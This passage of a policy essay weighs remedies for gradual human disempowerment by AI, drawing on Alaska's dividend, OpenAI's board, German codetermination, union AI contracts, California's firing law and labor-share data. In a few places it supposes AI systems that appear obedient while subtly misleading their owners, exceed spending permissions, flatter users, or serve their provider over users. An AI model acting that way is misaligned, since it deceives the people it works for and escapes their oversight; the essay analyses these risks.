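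The payments have reduced poverty without making people stop working. Berman and Reamey (2016), in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, estimated that the payments kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year above the poverty line. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. They found that the dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. One explanation is that some people worked less while recipients' spending created jobs for others. A dividend large enough to live on might have a different effect.

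Recipients have little control over the fund. They have no shareholder votes, and the governor chooses all six trustees. When oil prices fell and the state ran short of money in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he could do this, because the legislature must approve the payment each year and the governor can veto it.

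The dividend now competes with schools, roads and other public spending for the same earnings. In 2025 it was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula still in state law would have paid.

Alaskans still have influence as voters. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent opposed using some of the earnings to balance the state budget, and the dividend formula survived for another 17 years. The fund has given people income, but their say over it comes from ordinary elections. Whoever controls the payments can cut them, as with the hypothetical public fund discussed earlier.

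### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's history tests whether formal control changes a company's conduct. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money. It gave the nonprofit's board control of the company and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

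On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Five days after the firing, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

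OpenAI's directors lost, even though no court took away the board's power, because employees could leave for a rival with plenty of money and computing power. The board might then have controlled an almost empty company. This supports the competition version of the political-economic explanation over a simple ownership version. But the directors had acted over Altman's candor, not over whether to release a particular model, so the crisis is weaker evidence of how they would have handled a safety decision.

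In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, examined the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns, but the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general, its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions.

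Public officials therefore preserved a form of control that the board had been unable to use two years earlier. The public received no vote or dividend, though the foundation promised to spend an initial $25 billion on health and protection against AI risks.

It is harder to tell whether the nonprofit's control has made OpenAI behave differently. At the time of the restructuring, almost the same people sat on both boards. The company paused some training and abandoned a release in 2026, but customers and officials also favored caution. A decision by the safety committee to stop a release that managers and investors wanted would be better evidence.

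### Workers' representatives in Germany

German law reserves seats for workers on supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee a company's managers. Workers' representatives fill a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can still win a tied vote because they effectively choose the chair, who has a second vote.

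In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring worker directors at new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors invested more, had more capital per worker and outsourced less. They didn't pay higher wages for comparable work, and a larger share of their income went to capital.

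So the worker directors had some influence on what companies did but didn't get workers more money. They also didn't keep out new machinery, which suggests that workers didn't use their seats mainly to protect jobs from automation. Since they held only a third of the seats, the result doesn't show what workers would do with a majority.

Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* that Norwegian companies with worker directors pay more, but mainly because they are larger and more often unionized.

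Works councils have more direct power over technology. Employees elect them at individual workplaces, and employers need their agreement before introducing software that can monitor workers. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that works councils were associated with less digital technology overall, but with more of it in workplaces where many employees did physically demanding work. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots. These are correlations, and large,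 modern workplaces may be more likely to have both representation and advanced technology. Still, the pattern suggests that workers who have a say in decisions distinguish between machines that make their work easier and machines that threaten their jobs.

Employers can sometimes avoid the councils. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did and the rule on monitoring didn't apply. The council's power depended on how the company introduced the AI rather than how much it might change people's jobs.

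### What writers and dockworkers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its new contract let studios go on using AI but limited what they could do with it:

- AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio can't force a writer to use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
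- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

This gave writers income protection and a limited say. But the contract didn't prohibit companies from training AI on scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal. In late 2024, *The Atlantic* reported that technology companies had trained AI on a dataset containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The union then complained that the studios, which own most of the copyrights, had done nothing to stop it. The contract bound the studios, but the AI companies that had trained on the scripts had never signed it.

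The disclosure rule is also hard to enforce. If an executive gets a plot from a chatbot and retells it in a meeting, the writer may never find out. And the contract couldn't guarantee work. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios were making fewer series. The contract expired on May 1, 2026, so writers had to defend its terms in a new round of bargaining after less than three years.

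East Coast dockworkers won stricter limits on machines. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, already had a contract that banned fully automated equipment. In June 2024 the union broke off talks after finding that trucks in Mobile, Alabama, were passing through an automated gate without union labor. The terminal's operator said the system had been there since 2008. The contract had not stopped the practice, but the union could punish it after objecting.

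About 45,000 dockworkers stopped work for three days that October. The contract they later ratified runs until September 2030 and raises the basic wage from $39 to about $63 an hour. It keeps the ban on full automation and allows partly automated equipment only with job protections. According to press accounts, employers must add one worker for each new semi-automated yard crane.

The technology alone didn't decide this outcome, since the same machines were for sale on both coasts. The West Coast dockworkers' union agreed in 2008 that employers could automate, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now use driverless vehicles and automated cranes. East Coast dockworkers gained income and a veto, but truckers, importers and consumers had no vote on the contract, even though slower or more expensive ports might hurt them.

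### California's law on firing by AI

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on the use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. He had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. According to Elletson (*Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025), he objected that it would have required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notices.

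The new law takes effect on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets different rules depending on how much the employer relies on the system:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee.
2. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, for example by looking at the employee's work or interviewing witnesses.
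3. If the human can't corroborate the system's output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. The employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the data about the employee if asked.

The law gives the employee only a weak say, since she receives information and a human reviewer but no vote on whether her employer uses the system. It also doesn't stop a manager from replacing an entire department with AI. A companion law, described in National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, only requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. From January 2027, employers must state in the notice which jobs and functions they are automating.

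Legislators weakened the firing law before passing it. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' own right to sue for damages. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that protections for gig workers were also dropped. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors will have to enforce the law. A union can give up the law's protections in a contract if the contract does so explicitly and protects workers from management by algorithm in some other way.

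The $500 penalty for each violation may not persuade employers to review decisions carefully. If a proper review takes ten hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $600, more than the penalty. If the state punishes one violation in twenty, the expected penalty is $25. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could deter employers much more than the penalty if prosecutors bring enough cases.

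Another weakness is that the law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. An employer could claim that the system was only one factor among many. California partly anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a fired employee may never learn that her employer used a system, because the employer has to notify her only if it relied primarily on the system.

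### What similar laws have achieved

Nobody can measure the California law's effects before it applies, but New York City has had a related law on automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants. They don't have to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

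Few employers visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies can use the same software but have different duties if one says it gives more weight to its recruiters' opinions.

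Companies also had a reason not to publish. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but an unfavorable audit could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits in the law's first 16 months. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

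The city did little to find violations beyond relying on complaints, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had received none. This is probably because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them.

State auditors later tested the city's complaint line, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city has promised to handle complaints better and question employers more closely.

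European drivers got further in court. EU data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by automated systems, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed decisions to dismiss drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than "a purely symbolic act" and treated the dismissals as fully automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

The ruling also required Uber to explain its decisions, and the company didn't fully comply. A Dutch court later ordered it to pay €584,000 to two drivers from Britain and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The drivers gained money and a right to information, but no power over how Uber's system works. Few dismissed workers could have pursued the case alone, but these drivers had an organization, Worker Info Exchange, that could do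 it for them.

These cases suggest that a requirement for human review works only if someone outside the company can check that the review was real. The reviewer must also be able to disagree. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* explains that a newer EU law on platform work requires the staff who oversee automated decisions to have training and the authority to overrule the system. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. California's law gives reviewers no such explicit protection. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the platform rules into national law, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

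### Whether bargaining power would survive full automation

In all these cases, employers still needed people. Whether similar gains would last if AI could do all the work depends on what made them possible.

Suppose a container terminal has 500 workers and loses $10 million each day they strike, or $20,000 per striker. Automation then reduces the staff to 20 operators in a control room. If nobody else can run the cranes, a strike still costs the terminal $10 million a day, which is now $500,000 per striker. Once AI replaces those 20 operators too, a strike no longer costs the terminal anything.

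Bargaining power may therefore not decline steadily as automation spreads. The few workers left could become more powerful for a time, while those who have lost their jobs have no leverage. A union that judges its position by the strength of its remaining members might wait too long to act. The employer could also find it easier to replace or buy off 20 people than 500.

The other arrangements depend on workers in different ways:

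| | What upheld it | If AI replaced all workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Alaska's dividend** | Voters, within limits | It could continue, because people receive it as residents |
| **OpenAI's nonprofit control** | State attorneys general | Staff could no longer defeat the board by threatening to leave, though whoever supplies computing power still might |
| **German board seats and works councils** | Law and courts | Most would disappear, because they depend on having employees |
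| **Writers' and dockworkers' contracts** | The threat of a strike | They would last until they expire, with no strike threat to renew them |
| **California's firing law** | State officials | It would have nobody left to protect |

In the German case, workers can lose a legal right without anyone repealing it. A company that cuts its staff from 2,500 to 400 usually no longer has to give workers any board seats, even though its economic power may have grown. Rights that people hold as citizens or residents don't lapse in this way.

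In 2023, OpenAI employees used their leverage to bring back a chief executive, but employees at another company might use theirs to stop one from doing something dangerous. If AI did the research, both boards and chief executives could act without fearing a walkout.

Organizers reply that people should use their bargaining power while they have it to win lasting rules and property. Harry Bridges, who led the West Coast dockworkers, took this approach in 1960 because he believed the union couldn't hold off machines forever and should get a share of the savings instead. Employers gained the freedom to mechanize and in return paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for pensions and guaranteed wages.

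At about the same time, the union on the East Coast won a payment on container cargo to compensate for the work that containers would eliminate. The number of dockworkers in New York has since fallen from more than 30,000 to a few thousand, but union members still receive money from these payments. However, the union can still strike because every ship needs some workers, so this example doesn't show whether the payments would continue if it lost that power.

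Alaska is a better test of durability because its residents never had to threaten a strike to receive the dividend. The constitution protects the fund's principal, and the state has not spent it in almost 50 years. But ordinary law set the dividend formula, and politicians stopped following it when money ran short. This supports the organizers' reply, provided that people make their gains hard to undo. A constitutional share in AI profits would probably last longer than a union contract or a line in the yearly budget.

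Even a well-protected share might cover too little. The number of small German corporations that had to keep their worker directors after 1994 can only fall as companies close or merge. A stake in today's AI companies could similarly lose importance if new ones overtake them, as factories overtook farmland. Organizers would have to win a claim on future companies too, for example through a tax that new companies pay in shares.

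People with such a claim would still depend on the state's courts and officials, as Kulveit warns. The organizers' strategy is therefore strongest if it secures some control over those institutions as well as income. Members of a citizens' fund who elect its trustees and vote its shares would have more means of defending it than Alaskans have of defending theirs. None of the cases shows whether that would be enough against a government with a fully automated police force.

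## Which developments would favor design remedies and which would favor institutional ones

A future development can help us choose between design and institutional remedies only if it is clearly more likely under one account of structural disempowerment than under the others. The accounts to compare are the technical diagnosis and the ownership and competition versions of the political-economic diagnosis.

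Workers' falling share of national income and the spread of AI through the economy don't help decide between the accounts, because every account predicts both. Unfaithful AI can do widespread harm only if many people use it. Owners who want to keep the income from work have to replace workers with AI, and companies adopt it for fear of falling behind their rivals.

Suppose a falling labor share has a probability of 0.9 if the technical diagnosis is right and 0.95 if either of the other two accounts is right. Someone who initially considered all three equally likely would, after observing the fall, assign 32 percent to the technical diagnosis and 34 percent to each of the others, which is almost no change. A falling labor share may not even show that people are losing influence, since someone who expects AI to make everybody richer and freer can also expect profits to grow faster than wages.

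### Observations that would separate the accounts

As a rule, evidence for the technical diagnosis supports design remedies. Evidence for the ownership version supports wider ownership and organizing, and evidence for the competition version supports binding laws and treaties.

| Observation | What it favors | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **AI departs from its owners' instructions, at the owners' cost** | Technical diagnosis | The owners may have skipped checks to keep up with rivals |
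| **People lose similar amounts of influence under private, public and worker ownership** | Technical diagnosis over the ownership version | Competition could have the same effect on every type of owner |
| **Loyal AI assistants spread without legal pressure and help their users** | Technical diagnosis | Early users may be people who would have done well anyway |
| **AI obeys its owners while people without capital lose income and political voice** | Ownership version | The losses may have started before AI, or rivalry may have forced the owners' hand |
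| **Places that use the same AI models have very different outcomes** | Ownership version | The places may also differ in wealth, industries or exposure to competition |
| **Companies leave cheap, known fixes unused because they would cost revenue** | Ownership version | The fixes may work only in tests, or the companies may fear losing customers to rivals |
| **Owners want restraint and can't afford it alone** | Competition version | Owners may exaggerate what restraint would cost them |

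Similar losses under different owners are weak evidence for the technical diagnosis, because the competition version predicts them too. A better study would compare four groups of organizations that use the same AI model: broadly owned ones with and without rivals, and narrowly owned ones with and without rivals. A city's water utility, for example, belongs to the public and has no rivals.

People would keep more influence in the two broadly owned groups if ownership is decisive, or in the two groups without rivals if competition is. If the technical diagnosis is right, people would lose influence in all four groups, and the water utility's AI would drift from its instructions about as much as the other AIs.

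When a company leaves a cheap fix unused, its response to a law requiring the fix can help show why. Opposing the law would suggest that the company wants the extra revenue it earns without the fix. Support is ambiguous, like the calls for regulation discussed earlier.

Researchers could test whether loyal assistants help by giving them to randomly chosen households and comparing their mortgage rates with other households' a year later. Users' satisfaction would not show that the assistants help, because people also like assistants that flatter them. Even if the assistants led to lower rates, the benefit might not last once lenders bought better AI than the households could afford.

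Predictions can also change what people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a bank run, in which customers expect a bank to fail, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A warning about structural disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts. Workers who believe the warning might win legal protection before they lose their bargaining power. The loss would then never appear in the data, and the warning would seem wrong even though it was correct.

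### A worked update

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone considers the three accounts equally likely and then learns that broadly owned firms hand decisions to AI as fast as other firms do. Later she learns that AI obeys its owners and that human influence is falling anyway.

To update, she multiplies the probability of each account by how probable the new observation would be if that account were true. She then divides each result by the total of all three, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

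| | Technical | Ownership | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Predicted chance that broadly owned firms hand off as fast as others** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after she learns this** | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **Predicted chance that AI obeys its owners yet human influence still falls** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after she learns this too** | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

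Under the ownership version, firms with different owners should make different choices, so the probability that broadly owned firms hand off quickly is only 0.2. Under the competition version, firms should make similar choices regardless of who owns them. The technical diagnosis is mainly about whether AI is faithful, so it does not strongly predict which firms will hand off fastest.

The news that AI obeys its owners is strong evidence against the technical diagnosis, because that news was six times as likely under either of the other accounts. It doesn't help her choose between ownership and competition, since its probability was 0.6 under both. She now considers competition four times as likely as ownership entirely because of how broadly owned firms behaved, so she should be more interested in binding rules than in wider shareholding.

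Someone who supports the technical diagnosis might object that 0.1 is too low. AI can appear obedient while subtly misleading its owners, so perhaps the probability of the observation under the technical diagnosis should be 0.3. The final probability of the technical diagnosis would then be 0.23 instead of 0.09, and the final probability of competition would be 0.62.

The calculation also assumes that, under each account, learning one of the two facts doesn't make the other more likely. This would be false if researchers measured human influence partly by counting handoffs, because fast handoffs would then lower the measured influence almost automatically. Suppose that, once the handoffs are known, the probability of the fall in influence is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 under the three accounts. The final probabilities are then 0.27, 0.15 and 0.58, and the case for competition is much weaker at 0.58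 than at 0.73.

Counting the same evidence more than once causes a larger error. After one survey of broadly owned firms, the correct probabilities are 0.375 for the technical diagnosis, 0.125 for ownership and 0.5 for competition. If three newspapers report that survey and she treats the reports as three surveys, she arrives at 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70, nearly ruling out the ownership version without any new evidence.

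Finally, she has assumed that one cause is decisive. Suppose she adds a fourth account, in which people lose influence through a combination of causes, and starts by giving each account a probability of 0.25. If the two observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 under the combined account, her updated probabilities are 0.06 for the technical diagnosis, 0.13 for ownership, 0.5 for competition and 0.31 for the combination.

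### Labor's share and young workers in 2026

Workers in the US nonfarm business sector received 53.0 percent of output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent in September, also a record low. The third-quarter share could be higher than that and still set a new record low because the bureau had since revised the second-quarter figure upward. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, implies a revised figure of about 53.4 percent.

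Most of the decline in U.S. labor's share of national income happened well before companies could buy today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. But by the FRED index, the share fell about 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 0.2 points a year since 1960. One year is too short to establish a new trend, especially when a revision can change a quarter's figure by half a point.

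There are also explanations other than AI for US workers' record low share of income. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom and came from older kinds of automation, cost control and capital spending. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, also names weaker bargaining power and globalization.

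The same year's labor share can also look like a break with history or the continuation of a long decline, depending on the data series. Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of US GDP as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, and their figure covers the whole economy. The bureau's series, which shows the long decline, covers only nonfarm business.

Payroll records give a better idea of who may be losing work to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

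Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks in people's place, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

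Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The summary of the paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices.

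Other researchers doubt that AI is to blame. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, consider the diagnosis flawed. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the financial company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption.

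This may show that AI helps firms grow, but growing firms can also afford more AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that are hard to measure. Both findings could also be true. An adopter might hire more young people while taking business from competitors, who then hire fewer.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without college degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, this suggests that the job market is weak overall. That weakness doesn't explain why young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind others of the same age.

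Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* argues that graduates' prospects had worsened for years before AI was common at work. Only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. This timing is good evidence that something else started the decline, but weaker evidence about the gap in the ADP data, which has continued to widen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that by November 2022, exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position.

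Readers could easily count the ADP study several times because SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* both describe its results. These descriptions are not additional evidence, but SIEPR also mentions separate studies that are. They found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the finding would not favor one account over another, because a young programmer whom nobody hires loses income whether owners wanted to save on wages or feared their rivals. The payroll records would be more useful if researchers could link them to each firm's owners, how much competition it faces and which AI it uses.

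### Who owns AI and who controls personal agents

Investment in AI is highly concentrated. McGeever writes that four large technology companies had committed around $650 billion to AI for 2026. Other stages of production are concentrated too. As discussed earlier, Nvidia dominates AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold a large share of computing capacity.

These figures don't show who owns the companies. To test the ownership version, researchers would need to know what share of AI companies' stock the poorer half of the population owns, how much of the profit reaches them, and how many of the shareholder votes they can direct.

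If people with nonvoting shares lost influence as quickly as people with no shares, that would favor voting rights over simple payouts as a remedy. If people with voting shares also lost influence that quickly, it would seriously weaken the case for ownership as a remedy.

The important question about personal AI agents is whom they obey when user and provider disagree. Even if a user pays for an agent and instructs it daily, the provider can restrict its advice or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, which shows only how many people the question affects.

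Researchers could test an agent's loyalty by asking it to compare its provider's subscription with a competitor's, or to draft a complaint about the provider to a regulator, and then making the same requests about an unrelated company. An agent that performs badly on every request probably has a general fault, but one that helps with complaints about every company except its provider is more likely to be serving the provider's interests, which is evidence for the ownership version.

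### What the proposed measurements leave out

Section 6.2 of the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues proposes ways to estimate how much influence people have lost. The evidence available in 2026 covers only part of what they wanted to know:

| Proposed measurement | Closest evidence in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Labor's share of GDP** | 53.0 percent of US nonfarm business output | How much of the decline is due to AI |
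| **AI's share of GDP** | Large investments in AI | A category for AI's output, separate from labor and capital |
| **Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI** | A study of more than 20 companies | A count across the economy |
| **People's relationships with AI** | Conversations with one company's model | Other companies' products, and effects over months or years |

According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of companies found that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This is useful evidence about people's tasks, but supervising a machine could mean being able to stop it or only being allowed to watch it.

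Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how much money AI spends without supervision and how much popular culture comes mainly from AI. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They would also track links between these areas, such as the use of AI in lobbying.

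More statistics of the usual kind would not fill these gaps. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role and combines data on investment, business adoption, robots, electricity demand and the labor market, but none of this data shows whose instructions the AI follows.

Most of the measurements proposed in 2025 have a similar limitation, because they estimate how much influence people have lost but not why. Suppose a company's AI spends $1 million without anyone reviewing it. The AI may have exceeded its permission, the owner may have wanted to avoid paying a reviewer, or she may have wanted a review but feared losing the contract to a faster rival. Total unsupervised spending would be the same in all three cases. A record of what the AI had permission to do, who gained and how rivals handled similar purchases would help distinguish them.

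*Reframing AI Loss of Control* ties control to achieving one's goals and notes that one group can have control while another doesn't. This suggests another missing measurement. Suppose a city uses AI to allocate public housing, and the council votes to put families with children first. Auditors could measure how long the allocations take to change, if they change at all. They could do the same after tenants win an appeal, to see whether control extends beyond the council.

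Measuring people's present influence would still not show whether its loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Two countries could therefore score equally low even if one could switch off its AI systems next month and the other had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work without them.

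There is also no agreed level at which to act. Kulveit and colleagues list critical thresholds among the questions researchers still have to answer, along with how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

Some of the data needed for better measurement already exists, such as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2026) monthly figures on employment by age and AI exposure. But choosing between design and institutional remedies requires data on AI's behavior combined with data on ownership and competition, and no comparable source yet provides this.

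### Acting before the evidence is clear

Waiting for clear evidence is sensible if people can still act once they have it, but they might not be able to. If a country automated its police while wages were still high, citizens could lose their ability to resist before the economic data showed anything alarming.

Governments may also have their attention on other problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative future around 2049 in which officials keep rushing to rescue sectors in visible crisis while people's role in the economy slowly disappears. The scenario shows why a slow loss could go unanswered even if statistics tracked it accurately, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

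Delaying a remedy can be better than adopting it now if it will still be available later. Suppose a remedy costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100, but only if a diagnosis with a 30 percent probability is correct. Adopting it now prevents an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 10, for an expected net benefit of 20. Waiting to learn whether the diagnosis is correct avoids the cost if it is wrong. If the remedy is certain to remain available, waiting has an expected net benefit of 27, which is 30 percent of 90.

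If the remedy has only a 60 percent chance of remaining available, waiting is worth about 16, so it's better to act now. Waiting becomes better only if that chance exceeds about 74 percent. The calculation leaves out harm done during the wait, which would strengthen the case for acting early.

Measurement should come first, because nobody can go back and record how companies made decisions before automating them. Records of AI instructions, permissions and human reviews are useful whichever account of the problem is right. Keeping them might burden small businesses, so a government could start with large companies and public agencies.

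If people have to win an institutional remedy by striking or voting, they also can't wait for proof that workers have lost their bargaining power, because by then workers could no longer use that power. If the ownership version turned out to be wrong, people who had won a secure claim on AI profits would still have an income that doesn't depend on their jobs.

Skills can also disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon replace, which makes the replacement harder to avoid. A hospital that stops training radiologists because it expects AI to read its scans could need many years to rebuild the profession if the AI performs worse than expected. Keeping some people in training costs money every year, but it makes the change easier to reverse. EconoTimes reports a related concern from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh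 and Samir Passi that long periods of automation may erode the skills people need to supervise AI.

Some limits are much easier to lift than to impose. A country that forbids AI systems to own property can allow it later if the ban proves unnecessary. If it allows ownership first, it may later have to confiscate assets from systems that run its banks or power grid. The same goes for the design remedy of requiring police and military AI to refuse illegal orders. The requirement has to be in place before the AI replaces the people who could have refused.

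Rivals have to reach agreements before one of them gains a lead that the others can't recover from. These agreements also depend on methods for checking compliance, which engineers would need to develop in advance, even if the competition version is right and the main remedy is a treaty.

Early limits will have drawbacks. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A stopgap is still worth having if it preserves people's ability to choose a better remedy later, but a country shouldn't count on it to last.

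Many design remedies can wait for better evidence because companies can correct the product after release, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o flattered its users. Developers have much less room for error with AI that trains its own successors or controls systems that people can't safely switch off, so they need to make sure it is faithful before they deploy it in those roles.

Legislatures can also wait to decide the size of public payments, provided that the legal basis exists. They could pass a law now to pay a dividend from AI profits if labor's share of income falls below 50 percent. The labor share could work as a trigger even though it doesn't show why people are losing income, because they need the money whatever the cause. The formula would have to allow for revisions to the data, perhaps by using a two-year average. It would also need stronger legal protection than Alaska's dividend formula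 had.

Breaking up large AI companies is the clearest case for waiting, because whether the benefit of spreading power more widely would outweigh the harm of a more intense race depends on which account is right. The worked update would support leaving the companies whole and binding them by law, but its numbers were invented. In the meantime, governments could block new mergers and require AI companies to keep their chip, cloud and model businesses separable, so that a breakup remains possible.
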